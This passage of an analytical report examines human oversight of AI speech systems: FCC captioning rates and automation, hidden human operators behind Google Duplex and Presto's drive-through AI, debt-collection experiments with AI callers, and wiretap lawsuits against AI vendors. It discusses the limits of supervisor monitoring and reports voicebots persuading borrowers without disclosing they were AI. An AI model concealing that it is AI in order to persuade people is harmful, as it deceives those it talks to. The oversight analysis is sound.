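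The FCC concluded that the single rate gave companies a substantial incentive to limit the use of assistants, even for users who preferred them. This doesn't prove that the rate caused the shift. Software was also faster and shortened queues, and many users liked it. But money probably explains some of the difference between companies that offered a choice and those that didn't.

The FCC had considered a lower rate for automatic captions as early as 2020, since they already appeared to be much cheaper, but decided that it didn't yet have enough data on their cost. By the time it had the data, most captioned minutes had moved to software. One competitor, RAZ Mobility, had also complained in 2020 that paying companies for automatic captions was wasteful because Google was captioning calls on its Pixel phones at no charge. The FCC bureau handling the ClearCaptions application replied that it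 had no authority to refuse a qualified applicant for that reason.

The FCC introduced separate rates in 2024. Its *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (2025) gives the rates for the first two years, and its June 2026 order of the same title gives the current ones.

| Year to June | Automatic, per minute | Assisted, per minute | Extra for better-paid assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
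| 2022 to 2024 | $1.30 | $1.30 | None |
| 2025 | $1.17 | $1.35 | $0.21 |
| 2026 | $1.05 | $1.40 | $0.22 |
| 2027 | $0.95 | $1.45 | $0.23 |

A company now gets the extra 23 cents if it pays the assistant at least $18.38 an hour.

The new rates greatly reduce the incentive to use software but may not remove it. For 2024, companies projected costs of $0.65 a minute for automatic captions and $1.32 for assisted ones. If those costs still held, a company would now keep $0.30 on an automatic minute and $0.13 on an assisted one, or $0.36 with the extra payment. Assistants' wages have probably risen since, which would lower both margins on assisted minutes. Companies that pay their assistants well may therefore earn about as much from assisted captions as from automatic ones, while the rest still earn more from automatic captions.

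Because companies are paid more for assisted calls, the FCC also had to define assistance. A company can charge the assisted rate if a person repeats the caller's words, types the captions or corrects the software's output, and works on only that call. If the person watches several calls at once, the company gets only the automatic rate. Without this rule, a company could have one person glance at twenty calls and charge the assisted rate for all of them.

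An insurer could use a similar definition when it buys "human-reviewed" transcripts. It could ask the vendor how many calls each reviewer handles at once and whether she listens to them.

### Quality standards arrive late

The FCC proposed numerical measures of accuracy and delay in October 2020, before it approved ClearCaptions. In February 2023, MITRE set up a working group of captioning companies, community advocates, academics and other experts to recommend such measures. The group finished its report in June 2024, when software was already captioning most minutes.

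The report makes six recommendations. It recommends that an accredited standards organisation begin formalising caption standards, and that measures keep improving with technology, because no single measure reflects quality for every user. It calls for more openness about research plans and results, and for a more transparent testing framework that covers accuracy, delay, punctuation and formatting, and sounds other than speech. Six years after the FCC allowed companies to use software alone, the experts still couldn't recommend a maximum error rate, and the report calls for further research to set thresholds for acceptable captions.

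Several companies and other commenters argued that the FCC should finish these standards before changing the rates. The FCC disagreed, because it didn't need a measure of quality to see that $1.30 was too much for something that cost $0.60. That seems right, since waiting would have preserved the incentive to replace assistants while people argued about how to measure the results.

In May 2024, accessibility organisations petitioned the FCC to stop companies relying exclusively on software and to require an option to switch to a human assistant at any point in a call. Users could then start with fast automatic captions and ask for a person if the captions stopped making sense or the call turned out to be important, such as one from a cardiologist.

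The right to switch would be a useful safeguard, but only against errors the user notices. Companies would also have to pay to keep assistants on standby. ClearCaptions had argued earlier that switching was a feature companies should compete on, and the FCC was reluctant to require it in 2021. The FCC's *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (2026), a set of proposals from January, mentions the petition but doesn't report a decision on it, and says the FCC is still developing numerical standards for captions.

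The same document says that automatic captions frequently approach or surpass the accuracy of human ones. It cites laboratory tests of four more companies that the FCC approved in 2024, so the case for software no longer depends on the tests from 2020. Recognisers have also improved. The average user probably gets faster captions than in 2020, and they may well be more accurate. But users who regularly talk to a relative with a strong accent could now be getting worse captions.

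### Who controlled the pace?

ClearCaptions planned what looks like a staged withdrawal of people, and the stages were its own idea. The FCC would have considered an application to caption every call with software from the first day, and had already approved some such applications. It never limited the share of calls that ClearCaptions could automate or set a result that the company had to achieve before automating more.

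The company also went straight from assisted captions to unattended operation on some calls. Its plan had no intermediate stage in which assistants spent a few months correcting the software's captions on real calls. The experiments with student caption editors showed that live correction is hard, so this stage might not have improved the captions much, but it would have shown what kinds of errors the software made. Without it, ClearCaptions controlled the risk only by limiting how many users the software served.

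Overflow calls could have provided a good comparison between software and human assistants. Calls went to software mainly when the assistants were busy, so the two groups of calls should have been fairly similar. With users' consent and an exception to the rule against keeping recordings, the FCC could have had people check a few hundred real calls from each group and compared the error rates before ClearCaptions expanded. Instead it could compare waiting times, which were certain to favour the software.

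The two-year trial didn't slow the industry either. ClearCaptions' conditional certification was due to end in April 2023. By then, companies had probably already moved more than half of all minutes to software, since the average was 43.5% in 2022 and 74.6% in 2023. If the FCC had found a serious problem at the end of the trial, the industry would already have made much of the switch.

Some trials have no firm end date. In January 2024, the FCC gave Global Caption, which provides captioned calls in prisons, a two-year conditional certification. The FCC's *Extension of Conditional Certification of Global Caption, Inc* (2026) extends this for the second time, to June 2027, because the FCC needs more time to consider the company's applications. Cutting off prisoners' captions because of a slow review would have been worse than extending the trial, but repeated extensions give users much less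 protection than a trial that ends unless the company passes.

Going back to human assistants would also be hard. If software handles 85% of minutes, putting an assistant on every call again would take nearly seven times as many assistants. The FCC thinks companies can hire them more easily than the sign-language interpreters who work on video calls, because the job needs less training, but companies would still be very unlikely to hire enough within a week.

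A simple remedy would have been to limit the share of minutes each company could automate. The FCC could have set the limit at 20%, then 50%, and so on, as long as regular test calls showed no increase in vital errors for any major accent or type of call. The FCC would have had to choose a way to measure vital errors before experts agreed on one. But even an imperfect limit on these errors would have protected users better than no limit, and the FCC could have revised it as the measures improved.

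### Text relay

The FCC now faces many of the same questions about text relay, a service for people who have trouble hearing or speaking. The user types a message, and a human assistant reads it aloud to the other person and types the spoken reply. Software can do both jobs with a synthetic voice and a speech recogniser. In late 2024, the FCC conditionally certified two companies, InnoCaption and Nagish, to provide text relay this way. T-Mobile still uses human assistants.

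In January 2026, the FCC asked whether it should make sure that assisted text relay doesn't disappear entirely, perhaps by requiring every company to offer a human option. It also asked whether text relay should have a stricter accuracy standard than captioned calls. There is a strong case for a stricter standard, because most text relay users rely on the text alone. If software turns "don't take the tablets" into "take the tablets", a caption user might hear the missing word, but a deaf text relay user can't.

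Accessibility groups have again raised concerns about how the software performs on real calls. The FCC is asking about much of what these groups requested for captions, including whether an independent body should do most of the testing, whether companies that use both methods should report the results separately, and whether to publish them. It also asks what should happen to a company that falls short, such as having to submit an improvement plan or losing some of its payments. As with captions, the FCC approved the software before asking about standards.

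The FCC has also kept a single rate for text relay, with or without an assistant. It pays about $2.27 a minute in the year to June 2027, more than twice the rate for automatic captions. The January proposals raise the concern that a company offering both services could bill caption minutes as text relay. They cover the incentive to replace assistants in less detail, although the FCC may consider separate rates later, and InnoCaption has suggested that it should. Under the single rate, a company that replaces a text relay assistant with cheaper software can keep the whole saving.

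## What happened when AI that talks to customers was deployed with human operators behind it?

Since nobody can approve a voicebot's replies before the customer hears them, some companies have people monitor calls live and take over when the software gets stuck. Google used such operators when it introduced a phone-booking service, and later said it had automated 99% of the service's calls. Presto Automation, which sells ordering software to drive-through restaurants, told investors that its product eliminated human order-taking, even though workers in the Philippines and India were typing in the orders.

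### How a live takeover works

Suppose an insurer's voicebot has asked a caller for her policy number three times and still can't find the policy. An operator can rescue the call only if something alerts him to the problem and he works out what the caller wants before she hangs up.

The software can itself alert an operator when its confidence is low, or when the caller keeps repeating herself or asks for a person. *Google Duplex* (Leviathan and Matias, 2018) describes a system that could recognise when an appointment was too complicated for it and signal to an operator. But like the confidence scores used in exception review, these alerts miss mistakes that the software is confident about. An operator might catch such a mistake if they were already listening to the call, but not if they were waiting for an alert.

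An operator who joins a call late also has to catch up. Two minutes of conversation at 150 words a minute makes a 300-word transcript, which takes 75 seconds to read at 240 words a minute while the caller waits. A summary is quicker to read but may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the trouble. The last few exchanges may be enough for a lunch order but probably not for a disputed insurance claim.

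On an earnings call in May 2024, Presto Automation described five ways to divide drive-through orders between software and people.

| Mode | Who handles the order |
|---|---|
| Pure AI | The software, which passes orders it can't handle to restaurant staff |
| Unsupervised AI | The software, with remote operators joining from a shared pool if a problem comes up |
| Supervised AI | The software, with a remote operator watching throughout |
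| Agent-led | A remote operator, who enters the order through the software |
| Snooze | Restaurant staff, for a set period such as 30 minutes |

An operator who watches throughout knows what the customer has said, but watching takes about as long as taking the order. A shared pool of operators needs fewer people. Presto had worried that pooled operators would have too little time to view the order, but said they did better than expected in an initial test. Presto's "AI efficiency" figure rose from about 45% to 70%, but the company didn't define the term or report how many orders were right.

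### How many calls can one person watch?

Sanas, a speech software company, advertises a product that lets one supervisor watch up to four AI calls. According to Foroudian (2026), in *Sanas Supervised AI for contact centers*, the product alerts the supervisor when a call needs attention, and the supervisor can listen in, privately guide the AI, or take over the conversation and hand it back. In November 2026 the product was available by invitation only, and Foroudian cites no test showing that four is a safe number.

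The right number of calls per supervisor depends on how often calls need help. If a supervisor covers four calls and each needs her 5% of the time, then when one call needs her, there is about a 14% chance that at least one of the others does too. If each needs her 20% of the time, the chance is 49%. These figures optimistically assume that calls need help independently. If the insurer launches a product whose name the recogniser doesn't know, all four calls could fail together.

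Pooling operators helps a lot with ordinary failures. Ten people sharing 40 calls have the same workload as ten people watching four each. But if each call needs help 5% of the time, the chance that all ten are busy when another call needs help is far below 1 in 1,000. If each call needs help 20% of the time, that chance rises to roughly one in four. The drawback is that a pooled operator usually joins a call she hasn't been following.

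Operators' attention, more than their availability, may limit how many calls each can supervise. More than half of the people who corrected live captions for Kuhn and colleagues couldn't follow even one video. Supervising a voicebot is less demanding than correcting every line, but an operator seems unlikely to follow four conversations closely enough to notice a wrong policy number.

An insurer could find out how many calls one supervisor can handle at once by having employees pose as callers and make some calls go wrong while she watches two, four or six at a time. It should record how long she takes to step in and whether she fixes the problem. Some of the staged failures should produce no alert, so that she can find them only by listening.

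### Google Duplex

Google announced Duplex in May 2018 as software that would phone restaurants and hair salons to make bookings for users. Google limited it to a few narrow tasks. A speech recogniser turned the other person's words into text. A neural network then chose a reply based on that text, the audio and the conversation so far, and a synthetic voice read the reply out.

When Google taught Duplex a new kind of task, experienced operators monitored its live calls and could change what it did during the call. Leviathan and Matias compare them to instructors supervising a student. Once Duplex reached the quality Google wanted, it made those calls without supervision. Withdrawing operators one task at a time is sensible, because good results on restaurant bookings don't show that the system can book haircuts. But Leviathan and Matias don't say what quality Google required or how Google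 measured it.

Popular Science's *This is what it's like to speak with Google's reservation-making AI service* reported Google's estimate that Duplex worked without human help about four times out of five. A year later, The New York Times's *Google's Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* (2019) reported Google's figures that about 25% of calls started with a person, and that a person stepped in on about 15% of those that started with the software. By these figures, the software handled only about 64% of calls alone (0.75 × 0.85).

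Duplex's software finished 85% of the calls it started, slightly more than the earlier estimate of four in five. That estimate may therefore have left out calls that a person made from the beginning, so Duplex had not necessarily got worse.

The Times also tried the service and got four bookings, three of them made by people. If 36% of calls involve a person, at least three of four calls would involve one about 14% of the time, so the test doesn't contradict Google's figures. One waiter asked the caller whether he was a robot. The caller laughed and said no, and Google later confirmed that he worked in a call centre.

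Google used people partly for reasons unrelated to Duplex's ability to hold a conversation. A person might make the call if Google wasn't sure the restaurant took bookings or suspected the user of being a spammer. The executive in charge said Google wasn't aggressively trying to remove people from the process, because that could make the calls worse for the businesses answering them. Google also seems to have been slow to use what it learned. The day after a person booked a table at a Tibetan restaurant, Google had a person phone the same restaurant again.

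By 2020, Google was reporting much more automation. Google's *Duplex is getting smarter and making life a little easier* says that software handled 99% of Duplex calls from start to finish and that Duplex had completed more than a million bookings. Google attributes the greater automation to better speech recognition, speech synthesis and language models.

The mix of calls had also changed. Google was now using Duplex to ask businesses about their opening hours and takeaway service, and had made over three million updates to their listings. Asking about opening hours is easier than booking a table, so some of the rise from 64% to 99% probably came from easier calls. Google also didn't publish an error rate, and a fully automated call can still end with a booking for the wrong day. Duplex is therefore good evidence that a company can remove nearly all the operators from a narrow, low-stakes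 task, but weaker evidence of how accurately the task is done afterwards.

### Presto's drive-through orders

Presto's main business was tablets that let diners pay at the table. In 2021, as it prepared to go public, it began promoting Presto Voice, which takes spoken orders at drive-throughs. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, later investigated what the company had told investors. *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order from that January, sets out the SEC's findings.

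Until September 2022, every Presto Voice unit in commercial use ran on software from another company, Hi Auto, but Presto called it "our technology" in public filings. Presto's executives knew that Hi Auto's system had some human support, but didn't know how much.

Presto then introduced its own software. A speech recogniser turned each customer's order into text and displayed it to workers abroad, mainly in the Philippines or India, who entered the order. The software then read a confirmation to the customer. It couldn't process any order without a worker. In June 2023, Presto began testing a version that could complete some orders by itself, but workers still had to enter about 70% of orders.

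Between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto claimed in five registration statements, which companies file to sell shares to the public, that Presto Voice eliminated human order-taking. It also reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%. Presto counted only interventions by restaurant staff, so a worker in Manila could type in the whole order and Presto would still record no intervention. Investors could reasonably have taken the rates to mean that software completed at least 95% of orders alone.

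Presto Automation's *Form 8-K* (2023), a filing from December of that year, finally separated the measures for restaurants using its own software.

| Measure | Share of orders |
|---|---|
| Restaurant staff didn't have to take over (average across all restaurants) | 85% |
| Remote workers didn't have to enter the order (restaurants testing the newest version) | About 30% |
| Remote workers didn't have to enter the order (all other restaurants) | 0% |

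Even the 30% had human supervision, because workers watched those orders and stood ready to correct them.

Presto's executives knew how much its system relied on human workers well before investors did. In October 2022, one executive warned colleagues not to mention an "automation rate" to customers because it implied that nobody was supervising. In January 2023, another objected that the company was advertising 95% accuracy to investors without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto began correcting the record only after it learned of the SEC's investigation. In November 2023, it disclosed that over 70% of orders needed a remote worker. A month later, it explained that this figure applied only to the few restaurants testing the newest version, and that every order elsewhere needed one.

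An analyst who covered Presto's shares didn't know how much the company relied on people until the November filing, and told the SEC the information would have mattered to their rating. Presto had raised about $9.5 million from investors in May 2023, when it had not yet corrected its claims about eliminating human order-taking.

The SEC found that Presto had broken securities law and ordered it not to do so again. Presto agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings. One of the main provisions requires only negligence, so the order doesn't establish that Presto intended to deceive anyone, though the internal messages make an innocent misunderstanding hard to believe. The SEC (2025) says it imposed no fine because Presto had cooperated and taken remedial steps. It also considered the company's poor finances. Nasdaq had suspended trading in Presto's shares in August 2024.

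### Did the operators hold the software back?

In May 2024, Presto tried removing the remote workers. In the new "Pure AI" mode, the software took the order alone and called restaurant staff if it got stuck. Presto said its AI efficiency rose from around 50% to around 80% at the first test site.

In Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*, Gee Lefevre, the interim chief executive, argued that operators had stepped in too often. He said this made the software look less capable than it was and kept it from learning, because operators took over unusual orders before it could finish them.

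Operators probably stepped in too early. Someone responsible for getting orders right has good reason to take over at the first hesitation, and then nobody can find out whether the software would have recovered. But the rise to 80% doesn't show that those takeovers were unnecessary. In an invented example, operators take over 50 of every 100 orders. Without them, the software gets 24 of those 50 right, gets 6 wrong without flagging them, and passes 20 to the staff. Its efficiency rises from 50% to 80%, even though those 6 customers get the wrong food.

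Lefevre said Presto had also adjusted the software's confidence thresholds so that it would go further before a human stepped in. That would increase the share of orders it finished on its own even if the software hadn't improved. Presto didn't respond when Restaurant Dive asked how the software had become more autonomous.

The argument about learning is partly right. If an operator always takes over when a customer asks for half a portion of onions, the software gets no practice with the rest of the conversation. But the operator also enters the correct order, which can become a training example. If the software finishes alone and nobody checks the result, Presto has a recording but doesn't know whether the software was right. Removing operators therefore gives the software more practice with difficult orders but leaves less information about which ones it handled correctly.

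Presto could have tested both claims by randomly assigning orders at the same restaurants to early takeover, late takeover or no takeover, and having people compare the recordings with the food ordered. To test learning, it could have trained one copy of the software on each group's orders and compared the copies on new orders. A result from one restaurant, with no error rate or comparison group, is very weak evidence. Presto also needed good news, because it had just told investors that its money would last until mid-June, and removing operators would improve its margins.

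The restaurants may not have gained much either. If the software completed 80% of orders at the test site, restaurant staff presumably handled the other 20%. Five months earlier, when remote workers were helping the software, staff took over an average of only 15% of orders across Presto's restaurants. This isn't a fair comparison because the sites differ, but restaurant staff may have taken on some of the work previously done in the Philippines.

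Lefevre told investors that people would still play a crucial role, and said that full autonomy was generally less accurate than AI with human support.

Presto's main lender later foreclosed on the company, and a group that included the lender bought it. According to Restaurant Business' *Presto raises $10M to fuel its AI drive-thru system*, 12 restaurant brands were using Presto's software at hundreds of locations in January 2026. Co-founder Krishna Gupta said accuracy had improved but wouldn't give a figure. Customer Experience Dive reports that Presto again declined to share detailed results when Dairy Queen expanded its trial to at least 25 franchisees that spring. The software may be much better now, but outsiders still can't tell how much of the work people do.

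### Experiments with AI and human callers

Some companies have compared AI with human callers by assigning calls at random. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), one of the most thorough studies, analysed calls from a large Chinese online lender to borrowers who had missed a payment.

Each month, the lender set aside a random 10% of newly overdue debts above 300 yuan (about $42). AI called half of these borrowers until the fifth day, and then human callers took over. People called the other half throughout. By day 5, the AI group had repaid 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount, with later payments counted for less. The human callers then closed most of this gap, which shrank to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30.

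But the last 0.8 points barely shrank over the next 11 months. Borrowers who had first heard from AI were also 1 to 2 points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 payments. When the first call came from an inexperienced human, later callers made up the difference within days. A company that plans to use people as a backup therefore can't assume a later handover will fully undo the effect of the AI's calls.

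Choi and colleagues also studied what happened when people never took over. The lender left nearly all debts of 300 yuan or less to AI permanently, so the researchers compared debts just below this limit with debts just above it. The AI collected less, with a gap that peaked at 9 points after about a month and was still about 5 points after a year.

One reason may be that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine. In the first conversations, borrowers weren't quicker to hang up on the AI than on human callers, but they talked to it for 31 seconds less on average. They were also 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay, and those who did promise were less likely to keep their word.

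Even after subtracting human callers' salaries, Choi and colleagues found that the AI was no more profitable than the callers on small debts and less profitable on larger ones. They left out the costs of recruiting and training people and of developing the AI. The lender's software dates from around 2021, and current voicebots hold much better conversations, so the measured gap is probably out of date. It is less clear whether people would feel as bound by a promise to a better bot as by a promise to a person.

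*Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports a very different result, based on two randomised experiments in loan collection. AI outperformed human workers by 49% to 94% when it displayed an emotion that suited the situation. It showed the required emotions more accurately than people did, but this didn't help when the emotion was wrong for the context. Borrowers weren't told they were talking to AI.

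Choi and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Luo and colleagues in which AI callers were as good as proficient salespeople at persuading borrowers to renew a loan. When the AI said at the start of the call that it was AI, its success rate fell by 80%. A company that tests an undisclosed voicebot may get results that it can't repeat once it tells callers they are talking to AI.

AI seems to have an easier job when the other person wants the conversation to go well. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, although professional recruiters had predicted otherwise. Human recruiters still evaluated every interview and decided whom to hire. An insurer could let a voicebot collect the details of a car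 accident and leave the decision on the claim to an employee.

### Reversals and lasting automation

Commonwealth Bank had to reverse its voicebot job cuts, but many companies still expect to need fewer people. TechTarget's *AI should remove friction, not agents, from contact centers* cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that more than 80% of organisations expect to reduce customer-service agent numbers somewhat over the next 18 months. Most of the reductions are gradual, and AI isn't the only cause. Gartner also expects generative AI to cost more than $3 per resolved request by 2030, which could be more than some outsourced workers cost.

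McDonald's withdrew its drive-through voice AI from over 100 restaurants in 2024 but has since introduced a new system, as Entrepreneur's *Taco Bell Is Replacing Drive-Thru Workers With AI* reports. Burger King is still testing AI in 50 to 70 restaurants. According to Entrepreneur's *Burger King Is Rethinking AI Drive-Thrus*, an executive said in September 2026 that some customers drove off because they didn't want to talk to a bot. A measure of order accuracy would not include these customers, because they never order. The company is building a way for customers to choose to speak to a person.

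Taco Bell's voice AI takes orders at more than 900 restaurants, and the company plans to reach 1,500 by the end of 2026, according to Small (2026), in *Taco Bell Put AI in 900 Drive-Thrus*. Sales at these restaurants are about 1.5% higher because customers spend more per order. The parent company also reports that drive-through satisfaction has risen 6% and that employees stay longer, perhaps because they no longer have to take orders while preparing food. The restaurants with AI may differ from the rest in other ways, so the software may not account for all of these improvements.

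Hi Auto's system has also stayed in use. Keefner (2026), in *Conversational AI Drive-Thru*, reports that the chicken chain Bojangles uses it at nearly 500 restaurants and plans about 100 more by mid-2027. Bojangles had to add about 550 menu entries in the first month to cover what customers asked for, so the system needed much more than good speech recognition to work. Keefner warns against confusing the published success rates of around 98% with the share of orders that software completes alone.

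Checkers, whose restaurants used Hi Auto's software when Presto was selling it, is also expanding its use of voice AI. PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* reports that voice AI at Checkers and Rally's has processed more than 11 million orders in 2026, and that employees now have to step in about half as often. The company plans to have it in more than 360 drive-throughs by the end of March 2027.

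Most of these figures come from companies with a reason to present them favourably. Intouch Insight's *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026) provides an outside check, based on 120 visits by people posing as customers to Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's restaurants that were reported to use AI. The AI took at least part of the order on 92 visits and the whole order on 77. Orders were right 90.8% of the time, up from 82.5% in 2025, and visits took about as long as at the same chains' other restaurants. But nearly three in ten customers had to repeat something.

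The 90.8% is 109 of the 120 visits, so it seems to include orders that employees took. It is close to the 89.3% that Intouch found across its main study of 13 chains, and with only 120 visits the true figure could easily be five points higher or lower. The results suggest that drive-throughs using AI are now about as accurate as others, but they don't show that the AI is as accurate as an employee on the same orders.

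PYMNTS, citing QSR Magazine, says that AI at the same three chains completed 40% of orders without an employee. Based on Intouch's own numbers, the share would be 64% of all visits, or 84% of those in which the AI took part. The sources may differ on what counts as an employee intervention. All of these figures could miss remote operators, because a customer at the speaker can't tell whether someone abroad is typing in the order.

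### What hidden labour conceals

Using people to support a voicebot can be a good way to protect customers. But when a company attributes their work to the software, investors overestimate what the software can do and how cheaply the company can grow. In December 2023, Presto had contracts covering 404 restaurants and projected 1,270 by the end of 2024. If workers still had to enter every order, Presto would have needed to pay roughly three times as many of them.

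Buyers can misjudge the cost in the same way. Suppose a vendor charges an insurer $1.50 per call. The software costs 20 cents per call, and an operator's help adds $2. If operators help on 20% of calls, the vendor spends an average of 60 cents per call and makes 90 cents. If they help on 70%, it spends an average of $1.60 and loses 10 cents. The insurer sees the same price and accuracy in both cases, but in the second case the vendor will eventually have to charge more, improve its software or withdraw operators. If it withdraws them without telling the insurer, the accuracy the insurer measured during its trial may no longer apply.

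Relying on hidden operators also limits how many calls the system can take. An insurer that buys a voicebot to handle a surge of calls after a storm may find that the vendor doesn't have enough people on duty.

Callers lose the chance to decide what to disclose and to whom. Someone may be willing to tell a machine, but not a stranger in another country, about a medical condition. A duty to tell callers that they are speaking to AI doesn't solve this, because they will probably then assume that no person is listening.

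A buyer can protect itself by asking what share of calls involve a person who listens, types or corrects, wherever that person works. It should also ask for the error rate on calls that software handled alone, and check it by having the vendor run a sample of staged calls without operators. The contract should include both numbers and require the vendor to report staffing changes, since even an honest answer at purchase can be out of date within months.

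## What do the laws on recording, privacy and human oversight require?

When people review transcripts, the main legal risk is that they hear private conversations without the callers' consent. When software acts alone, the main questions are whether customers know they are talking to a machine and whether they can get a person to reconsider its decisions. Hiring an outside vendor adds a legal risk at every stage, because federal judges in California have let callers sue vendors that could use their calls to train AI.

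### The people who listened to voice assistants

In 2019, journalists revealed that Amazon, Apple and Google had people listen to recordings from their voice assistants, largely to check how well the software had understood them. Few users knew about this. A contractor let the Belgian broadcaster VRT hear more than 1,000 Google recordings, and 153 of them seemed to be conversations recorded by accident. Google had removed the account names, but VRT could still identify some speakers because they had said their addresses.

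A federal court approved a $68 million settlement of a seven-year lawsuit against Google on October 13, 2026, according to Mondaq's *HEY GOOGLE, THAT’LL BE 68 MILLION!* The settlement covers people whose devices recorded them when no one had said "Hey Google", and people whose recordings Google passed to outside reviewers. They will receive an estimated $2 to $10 each. Apple agreed to pay $95 million in a similar case about Siri. Because both companies settled, neither case established whether having people review the recordings was illegal.

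Being recorded is less of a surprise on a customer call, since the customer knows she is talking to her insurer and usually hears that it may record the call. But she may not expect a contractor at another company to hear her describe an illness.

### Redaction, access, retention and consent

A company can limit what reviewers hear by redacting calls, which means removing details such as card numbers before review. The software has to mute the audio as well as edit the transcript, and it can miss a card number that the recogniser got wrong. Redaction can also remove details the reviewer is supposed to check, such as a policy number. The insurer could instead give her only the few seconds in which the customer says the number.

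Reviewers can leak recordings, as Google's contractor did, so an insurer can limit access by blocking downloads, logging each playback and letting reviewers hear only the calls assigned to them.

Deleting recordings sooner limits how much anyone can leak. In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle US government claims that it had kept children's Alexa recordings for too long and undermined parents' requests to delete them. But an insurer needs old recordings to correct past transcription errors. It could, for example, delete most calls after six months but keep those that led to a cancellation for longer and let fewer people play them.

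The company should tell callers that people may listen to their calls, including people at other companies. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent is one of several legal grounds for using a recording, but the company must explain what it does with the recording whichever ground it relies on.

### Is the vendor a tool or an eavesdropper?

US federal law generally lets someone record a call if one person on it consents. California's 1967 Invasion of Privacy Act is stricter. Section 631 forbids learning the contents of a call in transit without the consent of everyone on it, and section 632 forbids recording a confidential call without that consent. Section 631 also covers anyone who helps or employs the eavesdropper, so an insurer could be liable for what its vendor does.

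People on a call can't violate section 631 by listening to it, so the lawsuits depend on whether an AI vendor counts as part of the company that hired it. The Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), in Taylor v. ConverseNow, discusses two old cases with different outcomes. In one, a man taped his own phone call, and the court found no violation. In the other, a woman had someone secretly listen to her call with her ex-husband, and the court said this could be illegal because it added an "unannounced second auditor". An insurer uses a transcription vendor to record its own calls, much as the man used his tape recorder, but the vendor is also a separate organisation with access to what the customer says, like the second listener.

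Judges have mainly used two tests to decide whether a vendor is a third party or just a tool of its client. Under the extension test, the vendor is a tool if it processes calls for its client and doesn't use them itself. Under the capability test, the vendor is a third party if it can use the calls for its own purposes, whether or not it does.

The wording of section 631 provides a reasonable argument for the capability test, though the test sounds harsh. One clause forbids learning what people say on a call, and a separate clause forbids using that information. If a vendor had to use the information to violate the first clause, the second would add little.

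### Taylor v. ConverseNow

Eliza Taylor phoned a Domino's in California and gave her name, address and card number to a voice assistant that answered in the restaurant's name. ConverseNow, a separate company, supplied the assistant. Taylor said in her complaint that she hadn't known ConverseNow was on the line and hadn't agreed to let it listen. She also said that live agents might listen in to help with complex orders and teach the software to handle similar ones.

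ConverseNow argued it was only an extension of Domino's. In August 2025, Judge Susan Illston adopted the capability test and refused to dismiss the case. She relied on ConverseNow's website and privacy policy, where the company said it used calls to improve its products.

ConverseNow also argued that the call wasn't confidential because nobody has a privacy interest in "pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms". The judge replied that Taylor had also shared her card details, which was enough for the section 632 claim to continue. A customer who gives an insurer her medical history would have at least as strong an argument that her call was confidential.

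The ruling allowed Taylor's claims to go ahead but did not find that ConverseNow had broken the law, as Mondaq's *The Chatbot On The Witness Stand* stressed in July 2026.

### Ambriz v. Google

Misael Ambriz sued Google over a call to Verizon's customer service centre, which used Google's Cloud Contact Center AI. This product can talk to callers itself or help the employees who do. The Northern District of California dismissed his first complaint but let him rewrite it (*Order Granting Motion to Dismiss*). On February 10, 2025, the court applied the capability test and let the rewritten complaint proceed. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) notes that under this test the ability to use the calls may be enough, whether or not Google used them.

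Google then argued that the companies had told their customers about outside service providers, according to MLex's *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails* (2026). The callers replied that Google couldn't rely on its clients' policies to show consent.

In October 2026, the court gave Google much of what it wanted. It sent the claims of people who had called Verizon, Uber and Discover to arbitration, a private process outside the courts, because the claims depended on those companies' privacy policies, which were part of customer agreements that required arbitration. National Law Review's *GOOGLE ARBITRATION VICTORY IN CIPA LITIGATION* adds that the court treated lack of consent as something the callers must prove. *Google Avoids Wiretap Claims Over AI Customer Service Calls* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that the judge also dismissed the claims of people who had called Home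 Depot.

The 2025 ruling therefore hasn't led to a finding that Google did anything illegal. The arbitration order also gives companies a way to keep such claims out of court without settling which test is right.

### Why training on calls matters

A vendor that trains its software on calls is hard to describe as a mere tool under either test, because training shows both that it can use the calls for itself and that it has done so. In August 2026, another judge let much of a lawsuit against the transcription company Otter.ai continue for this reason. According to National Law Review's *INVITED PARTICIPANT OR THIRD-PARTY EAVESDROPPER?*, Otter said its software was the meeting host's own recording tool, but the plaintiffs said Otter kept the recordings and trained on them.

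Actual training may also help plaintiffs show a concrete injury, which federal courts require. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* (2025) argues that an appeals court ruling about website tracking, Popa v. Microsoft, makes it hard to base a case on what a vendor could do with data. The judge in the Otter case distinguished Popa because watching someone browse a pet-supply website isn't like recording her talk to a doctor. But *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a judge dismissed a case about Google's Gemini because the plaintiffs hadn't identified any personal information that it had actually accessed.

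Training AI models on calls is also an issue under federal law. *When AI Answers The Phone* (Thomas, 2026) describes a patient's lawsuit over AI transcription of calls to dental clinics. An Illinois court dismissed the lawsuit in January 2026 because transcription was part of the phone provider's ordinary business. The patient filed a new complaint alleging that the AI was an optional extra and that the provider trained its own models on patients' calls.

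An insurer should therefore ask whether its vendor keeps calls or trains models on them, and forbid both in the contract unless the insurer has a good reason to allow them. This may not be enough under the capability test, since a vendor that promises not to use the calls may still be able to use them. It would be safer if the vendor couldn't access the calls, for example because the software ran on the insurer's own computers.

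EU law similarly treats a vendor that only follows the insurer's instructions as a "processor". If the vendor trains on the calls for its own purposes, it becomes a "controller" and needs its own legal ground for using them.

### What a recording notice covers

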